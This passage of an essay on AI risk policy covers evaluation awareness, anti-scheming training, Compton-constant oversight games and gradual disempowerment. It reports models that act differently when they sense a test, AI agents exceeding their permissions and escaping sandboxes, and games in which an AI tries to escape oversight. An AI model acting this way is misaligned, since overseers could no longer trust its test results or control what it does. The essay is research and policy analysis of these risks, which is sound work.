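Without a proof of alignment, developers have to rely on tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. The tests measured emissions accurately but poorly predicted how much the cars would pollute on the road. A language model can learn in training to distinguish tests from ordinary use, without anyone programming it to do so.

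Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions about where each came from. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

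These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may not think about this while working. The tests may also have been too easy to tell apart from real use, because they included many short questions while the real use included many coding sessions. Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real conversations depended on which model had written the transcript, and they adjusted their scores for this.

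A model's answers are a poor guide to what it represents internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models using 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt described the model as talking to a real user and the other as talking to an AI evaluator. They then found the average difference in each model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt. At the best layer of each model, this difference also helped to separate real conversations from benchmark questions, with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of the answers to test questions gave no sign that the model suspected a test, and the internal difference did little to predict which answers would mention one. A developer who searched only the text would therefore have missed most of what the models represented internally.

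Evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation is real. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the kind of test a model suspects also matters, since models are more likely to comply with a request when they think someone is testing their abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

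The problem is particularly difficult when training a model not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on such training in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The obvious way to judge the training is to compare how often the model acts covertly before and after it, but that comparison can be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

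Suppose a model never acts covertly when it suspects a test, but does so 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Before training, it suspects a test in 20 of 100 runs and acts covertly in 24 of the other 80. After training, it suspects a test in 90 runs and acts covertly in 3 of the other 10. The overall rate of covert action has fallen from 24 per cent to 3, although the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test is still 30 per cent. These figures are invented, but Li and colleagues report a sharp rise in test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in its training and 80 per cent by the end.

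Researchers could correct for this by looking only at runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, if they could identify those runs. They can also alter the model's internal activity to make it treat a test as real. Several studies that Li and colleagues cite found that this changes how safely models behave, which suggests that awareness of being tested affects the results. But the method is crude, and when Heidari and colleagues altered this activity too strongly, one of their models returned empty answers.

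### What newer models show

Developers' reports on their 2026 models suggest that the problem is growing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which did not always say when it suspected a test. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

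GPT-6 Astra is the most striking example. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. In a similar test, OpenAI hid a forbidden shortcut in the software around some hacking exercises. Sol tried to use it most of the time and Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in half of the cases Astra discussed in its written reasoning how it would be graded.

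Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Astra's unauthorised attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations illustrate this. Apollo Research, which also had early access to Astra, concluded that its tests were somewhat useless because the model was aware of being tested, according to Transformer. Transformer adds that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may be aware of being tested more often than recorded.

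Testing is still useful, because even the best model in Li and colleagues' study often misjudged which transcripts were tests. A badly motivated model that wants to avoid discovery therefore has to behave well whenever it is unsure, and developers can keep it unsure by making their tests more realistic. That should help with everyday misbehaviour such as faking results, because a model has many opportunities to do it and each one might be a test. It helps less with a takeover, because a model would need only one real opportunity, and a simulated chance to seize the world's computers is hard to make convincing.

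### The cryptographers' reply

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, agrees with much of this criticism of testing. It says that testing is crucial for finding failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". It draws a more hopeful conclusion than Großmann because two of its founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, come from cryptography, which once had the same difficulty. The third founder, the AI researcher Adam Kalai, left OpenAI's safety staff to start the institute.

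Codemakers used to invent a cipher, wait for someone to break it and then patch it. They could not test a cipher against every future attacker, just as AI developers cannot test a model in every future situation. Modern cryptographers solved this by defining security exactly. In one definition, which Goldwasser helped to introduce in the early 1980s, an attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted and has to guess which it is. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

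The definition covers every possible attacker, yet cryptographers can prove that a cipher meets it. They show that anyone who could win the guessing game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is impractically hard. If that belief is right, no successful attacker exists, so nobody has to examine attackers one at a time. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because cryptographers choose to build ciphers they can analyse.

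RESI hopes to find definitions and mechanisms of this kind for AI. Some safety goals already have a suitable form. For example, a bank's computers could reject any payment that lacks a staff member's digital signature. An AI agent cannot forge the signature without breaking the mathematics behind it, whatever its goals and however well it recognises tests. This gives stronger assurance than any number of trial runs could.

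The agent in this example might still steal the key or persuade an employee to sign, because a proof covers only what its definition includes. Nobody has defined manipulation, or harm in general, as exactly as a secure cipher has been defined. A cipher is also a short procedure that a person wrote, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers produced by training. RESI would deal with this by designing new kinds of systems with safety properties built in from the start, but developers would have to adopt them, and they would have to perform well enough to compete.

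Goldwasser has worked on both sides of this question. She co-wrote a proof, which Großmann cites against monitoring, that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. RESI considers such results useful because researchers can learn from them which problem to stop attacking and perhaps how to pose it better. That attitude served cryptography well. But RESI has not yet chosen its research topics, and it calls itself a bet that superintelligence can be made safe this way. For now, its argument is a good reason to fund the research but not evidence that it will succeed in time.

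### Whether the bomb would burn the sky

The Manhattan Project once had to rule out a possible disaster without testing for it. Physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that would consume the atmosphere. The reaction could spread only if the fusing nitrogen released energy faster than the hot air lost it. Adrian Kent (2003) writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that an analysis by Emil Konopinski and colleagues used well-established principles to refute the idea fairly definitively. Konopinski and his colleagues still mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and they wanted more research.

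The story usually includes a probability. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In a world of 2.3 billion people, a three-in-a-million risk amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. But Konopinski's analysis contains no probability, and Kent cannot see how anyone could have calculated one from it. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes another flat denial that the question was ever a matter of probabilities.

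People also disagree about when the physicists ruled the disaster out. Jason Matheny, then director of the research centre CSET, wrote that the calculations came only after Trinity. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* says that Bethe had found such a fire almost certainly impossible before the test, which fits the official histories better.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to do a similar calculation. "They have to calculate the percentage," he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He believes that if several companies agreed on a standard calculation, there would be political pressure to act on the result. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability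 that people will lose control of a superintelligence. The paper calls the story about Compton apocryphal and puts his limit at three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure.

Engels and colleagues based their own calculation on four games in which a weaker AI system, the Guard, tries to stop a stronger one, the Houdini. In one game the Houdini hides a fault in a computer program and the Guard tries to find it. In another, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company. They fitted curves to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were stronger by 400 Elo points, a gap at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to lose about ten games for every one won. Even with the best sequence of intermediate supervisors, the Guards would succeed in 9 to 14 per cent of cases in three of the games. In the fourth, a debate, they would succeed in 52 per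 cent of cases, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

If the same risk came up each time a new generation of AI took over the supervision, people would have an even chance of still being in control after

half-life = interval between generations × log(½) ÷ log(1 − p)

where p is the Compton constant. With a p of 10 per cent and a new generation every six months, the half-life would be a little over three years.

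The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark put the probability of an existential threat from highly advanced AI at 90 per cent. That is close to the failure rate in three of the four games. But Engels and colleagues warn that a simulated escape is very different from a real one, and that their games are much simpler than real oversight. They also note that well-known experts' estimates of this probability range from negligible to very likely. Tegmark's figure is better than an intuition because it comes from a stated method, but nobody knows how well success in these games predicts success against a real superintelligence.

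The Manhattan Project physicists knew what would have to happen for the atmosphere to burn, and the laws they used were the same in the laboratory and in the sky. When they lacked a measurement, they could assume the worst value those laws allowed and check whether the reaction would still die out. Nobody can do this for a superintelligence, because there is no agreed list of the ways it could take control and no law that limits how well it could plan or persuade. It might also behave differently when it is being studied.

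Bethe was reassured by a demonstration that the necessary conditions could not plausibly arise, which he thought made talk of probabilities pointless. Tegmark is asking companies for the percentage, which was the weakest part of the wartime story. A published percentage would still be useful, because outsiders could challenge its assumptions and a very high one would be a reason to stop. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders says he could accept the Trinity test because the evidence was overwhelming, but would probably have opposed it at a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom.

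Physics also gives a reason to be more suspicious of a low percentage. Around 2000, some physicists who reviewed a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory argued that it could not destroy the planet. They had good theoretical reasons, but they also said that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk that large would have meant an expected 600,000 deaths. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. He wants people, including experts with no stake in the result, to agree on the acceptable risk well before any such experiment.

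## Whether aligned systems would remove the existential risk

If every AI system did what its operator intended, there would be no danger of a takeover by a misaligned system, which is what a crash programme would mainly aim to prevent. But some operators want terrible things, and systems that each obey their own operators can still produce a result that none of those operators wanted. People could also lose their influence over society even if every system obeyed its operator.

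### When the operator is the danger

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that better alignment may make catastrophic misuse more likely. A misaligned superintelligence may take power for itself, while the people who control an aligned one may use it to take power. A would-be dictator could do little with a misaligned system because seizing a country takes many steps, and he could rely only on an aligned system to carry them out.

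Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that whether alignment allows misuse depends on the alignment target. They therefore reject the simple argument that alignment allows misuse by definition because an aligned system does whatever its operator wants. If the target covers the interests of everyone whose welfare matters, nobody is left outside it for the system to harm. Alignment with only the operator's intent doesn't protect people in this way.

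The risk also depends on what happens when operators change their minds. A statically aligned system keeps its operator's original goals, while a dynamically aligned one updates as the operator's goals change. Suppose a president who wants honest elections has an AI system run them. If she later decides to stay in office regardless of the vote, a dynamically aligned system will help her and a statically aligned one will not. But the static system will also keep its original goals if she changes her mind for good reasons, and it will then be a powerful system pursuing goals its operator no longer shares.

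Current techniques seem to involve a similar tradeoff. Training from human or AI feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to criminals. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, and a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. Representation engineering can make a model more honest or more deceptive. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback," which introduced one method of training from AI feedback, concedes that the method makes harmful systems easier to build.

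The techniques a person can misuse depend on their access to the model. Anyone who can type a prompt can try a jailbreak, but companies can restrict who retrains a model, and altering its internal activity requires a copy of the model. Developers have all of this access, and so does anyone who steals a model or downloads a published one. The most dangerous misusers may therefore be the developers, or a government that can coerce them.

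A very capable system could protect people by resisting misuse. However, few customers want an assistant that refuses instructions, and safety researchers often want systems that people can correct. Carlsmith relies on people's ability to correct an AI system to deal with its mistakes, but whoever gains control of such a system can also change it to serve a dictatorship.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say alignment may still be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse, depending on how much it does so and how much it reduces the risk of a takeover. They offer no estimates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of a takeover from 20 to 5 per cent and raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 1 to 8 per cent. Ignoring any overlap, the total risk falls from 21 to 13 per cent. If the technique instead raised the misuse risk to 18 per cent, the total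 would rise to 23 per cent, and people would be safer without it.

They think research on robustness could largely avoid the tradeoff. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which makes jailbreaks harder without giving anyone finer control over the system's goals. Robustness would do less to stop developers, who can retrain the model, and a robust system with bad goals might be harder to redirect. They are more tentative about AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the system tries to get round them. These safeguards could take account of who is using a system and why. They have more confidence in social measures, such as slowing the race between developers or making companies liable for harm, because these rarely reduce one risk by raising the other.

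### Harm that nobody intended

Großmann's third claim is that AI systems can cause serious harm without the bad intentions that misuse requires. He says alignment does not compose, meaning that individually aligned systems can form a group that is not aligned.

Großmann cites an experiment with models that their developer had trained to follow a set of ethical principles. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical. In another study, each agent had a default opinion, and pressure to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite one. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. He concedes that none of the studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they may show only that small faults grow in a group.

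Harm can also arise when no system is at fault. Suppose two rival states are deciding whether their automated defences may fire without an officer's approval. Approval takes time, so a state that requires it when its rival does not is more exposed to a surprise attack. Suppose the yearly chance of suffering such an attack is 2 per cent if both states are equally fast, 5 per cent for a slower state and zero for a faster one. Each state that drops human approval also adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an accidental war that would devastate both, because automated defences may respond to each other's moves before anyone can intervene. Adding these together gives each state's yearly risk of disaster:

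| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps human approval | 2% | 6% |
| State drops it | 1% | 4% |

A country lowers its own risk by dropping human approval, whatever its rival does. Two obedient AI advisers, each told to keep its own country safe, would therefore both recommend dropping it. Both countries would then face a risk of 4 per cent instead of 2. Making the advisers more obedient would not help, because they already do what their governments want.

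*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each state might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. In this example, a state is 3 or 4 percentage points safer when its rival keeps human approval. Each state would still gain by cheating, so an agreement would need inspections.

Arms races are much older than AI, and the one in this example comes from a conflict between governments, which aligned systems only carry out faster. That supports Großmann's claim but makes it less surprising. He also considers aligning whole groups of systems, but argues that the problem returns when one group meets another. If each state in the example were an alliance whose systems cooperated perfectly, the two alliances would still face the same choice.

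Someone might object that alignment was only meant to prevent catastrophes, and that most collective harms are milder. For example, a public office can cope with objections to a new road because writing one takes an evening, but it would be overwhelmed if everyone's AI assistant sent hundreds. Großmann answers that nobody can identify every catastrophic risk in advance, because small changes can build on one another. He is probably right, but he still needs to explain how harms as mild as an overwhelmed office could become existential.

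### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer such an account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, that dependence disappears, and people then find it harder to use their votes and purchases to get what they want.

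Suppose a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workforce goes on strike, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue, so it has to listen. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and wages provide only 10 per cent, the same strike costs the government 5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil money, which need their citizens' cooperation less. A weapon aligned with the government's intent would also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers can refuse.

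Competition makes this hard to avoid, since a company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that teams of people and AI assistants will compete with ordinary workers before autonomous agents do. If these teams are more productive than ordinary workers but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from those values while people still hold the jobs.

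Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome they describe, people remain wealthy but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Either outcome could occur even if every AI system followed its instructions.

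*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a loss of human influence permanent only when people have no realistic means of regaining it. Voters who usually follow an AI system's advice, but could still remove the government that relies on it, have not permanently lost their influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would reflect on the decline and organise against it, which could change its course. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI-assisted policing could prevent protests from having any effect. But Jedlička's objection is strong for the early stages, when people still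 have wages and can strike. His view is not entirely reassuring, because he also thinks AI could bring major social conflict.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

A society that loses influence in this way might still have a booming economy, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slow route that ends in collapse. She distinguishes decisive risk, which comes from an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

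Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments preoccupied with their own crises cannot cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Alignment would remove some of the errors that make this worse, but the hackers, propagandists and governments spying on their citizens could all be using AI that does exactly what they want.

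Small disruptions can add up. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than its reserves, which start at 100 points. Each year disruptions use up 8 points and repairs restore 5, so after 20 years the reserves have fallen to 40. A shock of 50 points, which the society could have survived at the start, would now destroy it. If people could restore 8 points a year, the reserves would never fall. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on repairs falling behind the damage, and Jedlička's objection applies here too.

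Civilisations have also collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. But the pandemic is better evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere than that people would be unable to recover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a more specific reason for concern, citing an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of the language-model use that businesses build into their own software. A fault at one of these companies could disrupt a great many businesses across the economy at once, though most such failures would be temporary.

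### Whether aligned AI could help in time

People who work on alignment can accept all of this and still think alignment is necessary, just as cars need brakes even though brakes don't prevent every accident. Carlsmith says that solving alignment is not enough on its own, and Großmann calls alignment an important form of risk control.

A more ambitious reply is that aligned AI could help with the dangers that remain. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with automated competitors, as well as better tools for forecasting and bargaining. The two rival states might use AI to help inspect each other's weapons. People could not safely rely on misaligned systems for this help, so alignment may be necessary for dealing with several dangers that it wouldn't remove by itself.

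But a delegate needs something to bargain with. Even a brilliant lawyer can win little for a client whose work nobody needs and whose vote changes nothing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies similar reasoning to institutions. They can protect a weak party by ensuring that a strong one would lose something in a conflict, but this protection may not last if the loss becomes small compared with what AI can produce. After that, laws would protect people only if another AI system that cared about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, enforced them.

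This partly supports the defenders, because people's safety would then depend on alignment more than ever. But the systems would have to be aligned with the interests of people in general. A system aligned only with its operator's intent would protect other people only as long as the operator wanted it to.

The help also has to arrive early enough. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) warns that the opportunity to set up protective institutions may diminish as AI becomes more autonomous. The abilities that would let AI redesign a tax system or monitor a treaty are much the same as those that would let it replace tax officials and inspectors. The help comes in time only if

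year AI can help + years needed to act on its help < year people lose their leverage

Suppose AI can give useful help from 2030, governments need eight years to act on it, and people lose their leverage in 2036. Governments would finish the reforms in 2038, two years too late. If they started in 2027 with human advice and also took eight years, they would finish in 2035, a year before people lose their leverage. More capable AI might draft the reforms faster, but voters and rival states would still have to agree to them, and more capable AI could also make people dispensable sooner.

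Nobody knows when humanity might lose control to AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose forecast Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and he places 80 per cent of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgement, and most experts' estimates may be lower, but if his dates are right, institutions that take a decade to build would often come too late.

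The timing also differs between dangers. With misuse, a defender who gets a new model before attackers do can use it to find and repair weaknesses, so a few months' lead could make a large difference. Gradual disempowerment may leave people years to respond but give them no clear warning. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want people to track measures such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. A threshold on one of these measures could provide that warning, but researchers don't yet know at what point people would be unable to regain their influence.

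Aligned AI is more likely to arrive in time as an adviser to institutions that already exist than as a substitute for building them.

### Limiting what AI systems aim for

Another proposal is to limit the scope of AI systems' goals instead of trying to perfect their alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. A system with an open-ended goal can almost always benefit from more power, whereas one that has to find a cure for a particular cancer may gain little from controlling a government. If nobody deployed superintelligence with open-ended goals, a slightly misaligned system would have less reason to take over. One person's values would also be less likely to determine the whole future, and people would not first have to agree on which values should do so.

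The limits would be hard to define. Even a modest goal can give a system some reason to seek power, because extra resources make success more certain and reduce the chance that someone will switch the system off first. A company could also ask one system to write a plan for making as much money as possible and another to carry it out. Each task looks limited, but together the two systems pursue an open-ended goal. Limited scope therefore has the same weakness that Großmann finds in alignment, since a group of systems may lack a property that each member has.

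Limiting AI's goals would also do less to reduce the dangers that remain when AI is obedient. Someone could order an obedient system to poison one city's water supply, which is a closed-ended goal. A thousand systems with narrow jobs can replace a thousand clerks as thoroughly as one ambitious system could. A state that restricted its own AI would also face much the same choice as it did over its automated defences, because it would be safer if its rival accepted the same limits but exposed if the rival did not.

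## What each framing recommends to governments and laboratories

A government that takes these dangers seriously has four main options. It can race to build advanced AI before its rivals, fund a crash programme on alignment, halt development until somebody solves alignment, or regulate AI as a continuing risk.

| Policy | Who decides | What counts as success | When development may proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
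| Race in a national programme | The president and the programme's director | Having advanced AI before a rival does | Always, and as fast as possible |
| Crash programme for alignment | The sponsor and the lead researchers | A method that makes very capable systems pursue their target | The research doesn't settle this, so the sponsor has to add a rule |
| Halt | Legislators, and eventually the parties to a treaty | Nobody builds superintelligence before it is safe | Once alignment is solved |
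| Regulate a continuing risk | A regulator, advised by independent evaluators | The risk stays below an agreed limit | Model by model, when the evidence is good enough |

Governments can combine some of these policies, for instance by funding alignment research and regulating companies at the same time. The policies differ most when nobody knows whether the next system is safe. A racing government builds it anyway, in case a rival does, while a halt forbids it. Regulation stops it only if the company has to prove that it is safe, rather than the regulator having to prove that it is dangerous. A crash programme doesn't settle the matter, because paying for research doesn't commit anyone to wait for the results. Hammond filled this gap with a separate rule that confined the riskiest training to government data centres.

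### Racing to build AI first

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. MeriTalk reports that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. According to *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, an online discussion of the report, the commission wanted Congress to offer multiyear contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority. The recommendation included no safety condition for going ahead.

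It also assumed that the race has a finishing line. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb changes its standing in the world. The value of AI rises by degrees, so a country whose systems are slightly behind still gets most of the benefit. If no single achievement wins the race, the leaders of a national programme may never feel able to slow down.

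The best argument for a national programme is that it could end the race between domestic companies. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and a year ahead of the best Chinese one. If it finds a safety problem that takes six months to fix, it will lose its lead before it finishes. If the government merged the American companies into one project, that project could take the six months and still be ahead of China. One public official would also be responsible for the decision.

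But China might respond to the merger with a national programme. If that cut the American lead from a year to one month, the merged project would have less time for safety than the separate companies had. In this example, the merger helps only if the lead over China stays above two months. The project's leaders would also have to be willing to use their lead for safety work, which is hard for people who got their funding by promising to win a race.

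The reaction abroad could also be violent. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in March 2025 that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage, including attacks on data centres. Max Tegmark had responded to the commission's proposal by calling an AGI race "a suicide race". Both warnings are reasons not to announce a merger as a bid for dominance, but they don't show that a merger would make matters worse, since the two countries are already competing.

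### Gibbons's critique

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons examines comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026). She looks at who controls each technology, how people keep it safe, and how the Manhattan Project framing affects policy.

Only the US president can order a nuclear launch, and Gibbons thinks the heads of AI companies have a similar power when they decide to release a model that could harm millions of people. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors. She concludes that company goodwill is not enough and that every developer needs oversight and regulation.

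Her argument partly supports a national programme, whose head would at least answer to an elected government. But she notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having sole authority over nuclear weapons. A national AI programme might only transfer that kind of authority from a chief executive to a president. In September Donald Trump said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ.

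On safety, she borrows the Pentagon's term "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armies guard warheads and try to make unauthorised use impossible, whereas AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. She says that if AI is as dangerous as some experts claim, it should meet the same standard, though she doubts it can. She wants stricter sandboxes, and suggests that protecting the public may also require later releases and tight limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

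A national programme could apply some of these measures more easily than a company, because it would not depend on sales. But AI agents, unlike warheads, can escape on their own, as OpenAI's did from their sandbox in July, and a national programme would still have that problem.

Gibbons introduces the Manhattan Project framing with Albert Einstein, who late in life called signing the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt his biggest regret. The physicist Leo Szilard wrote the letter to warn that Germany might be building a bomb. Gibbons wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats from AI, but the letter helped start a project whose leaders believed they had neither. Their fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, though it proved mistaken.

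### Whether such a project should be secret

The main argument for secrecy is that it helps prevent theft. If a rival steals the finished model, a year's lead disappears immediately, along with the time for safety work that the lead was supposed to provide. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies. Secrecy can also keep dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, away from criminals.

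The case against secrecy is that it also protects mistakes from criticism. *Are you really in a race?*, a forum post about Szilard and the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg, advises experts to check that a race exists, to be wary when officials stress secrecy, and not to give up their own influence too easily. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent while the German threat that justified their work was fading. Franck's group did put its objections to the government in 1945, but the public knew nothing about the debate and so could not take part.

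Secrecy would harm an alignment project more than it harmed the bomb project. Alignment has no equivalent of the Trinity test, so researchers depend on outsiders such as METR to find faults in their reasoning.

These two cases concern different kinds of information, so a government could keep a model's code and weights (the numbers that training produces) secret while publishing its safety tests, its incidents and the reasons for its decisions. A few facts would belong to both kinds. For example, a description of a flaw in a monitoring system also helps anyone who wants to evade it. Inspectors with security clearance could check these facts.

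In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI whatever critics say, as they have with other technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. He accepts that the security risks are real but fears that control will end up with the intelligence services or unpredictable political appointees, so he wants security measures that spread some of the power. Two months later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force.

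### Halting until alignment is solved

MIRI wants a halt because it expects the first critical attempt to fail. The closest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* says the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

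Neither the ban nor the pause in the bill depends on solving alignment. The ban would continue even if researchers found a reliable method, and the pause would end when the rules arrived, with or without one. Sanders and Casar thus avoid the hard question of who would declare alignment solved. Since no test can show that a superintelligence will always behave well, the result would depend largely on who judged it. A panel of company scientists might be satisfied too soon, while a panel that insisted on a mathematical proof for a general-purpose system would probably never be satisfied.

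The bill would also need a workable definition of superintelligence. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose an official definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If the official term covers ordinary chatbots, a ban will need a different term for what it prohibits.

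Its prospects are poor while Trump is president. Wiblin reports that the November elections gave the Democrats 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. A bill that every Democrat supported would need 4 Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects more from measures that both parties like, such as protecting models from theft, stopping chip smuggling and perhaps making companies report incidents to Congress.

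A national ban also leaves other countries free to continue. Supporters can reply that America has the most advanced companies, so stopping them would remove the nearest danger and give diplomats something to offer. That is reasonable if America has a long lead, but the ban would delay the danger less if China were only a few months behind.

### How Anthropic changed its promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and the new approach as more flexible.

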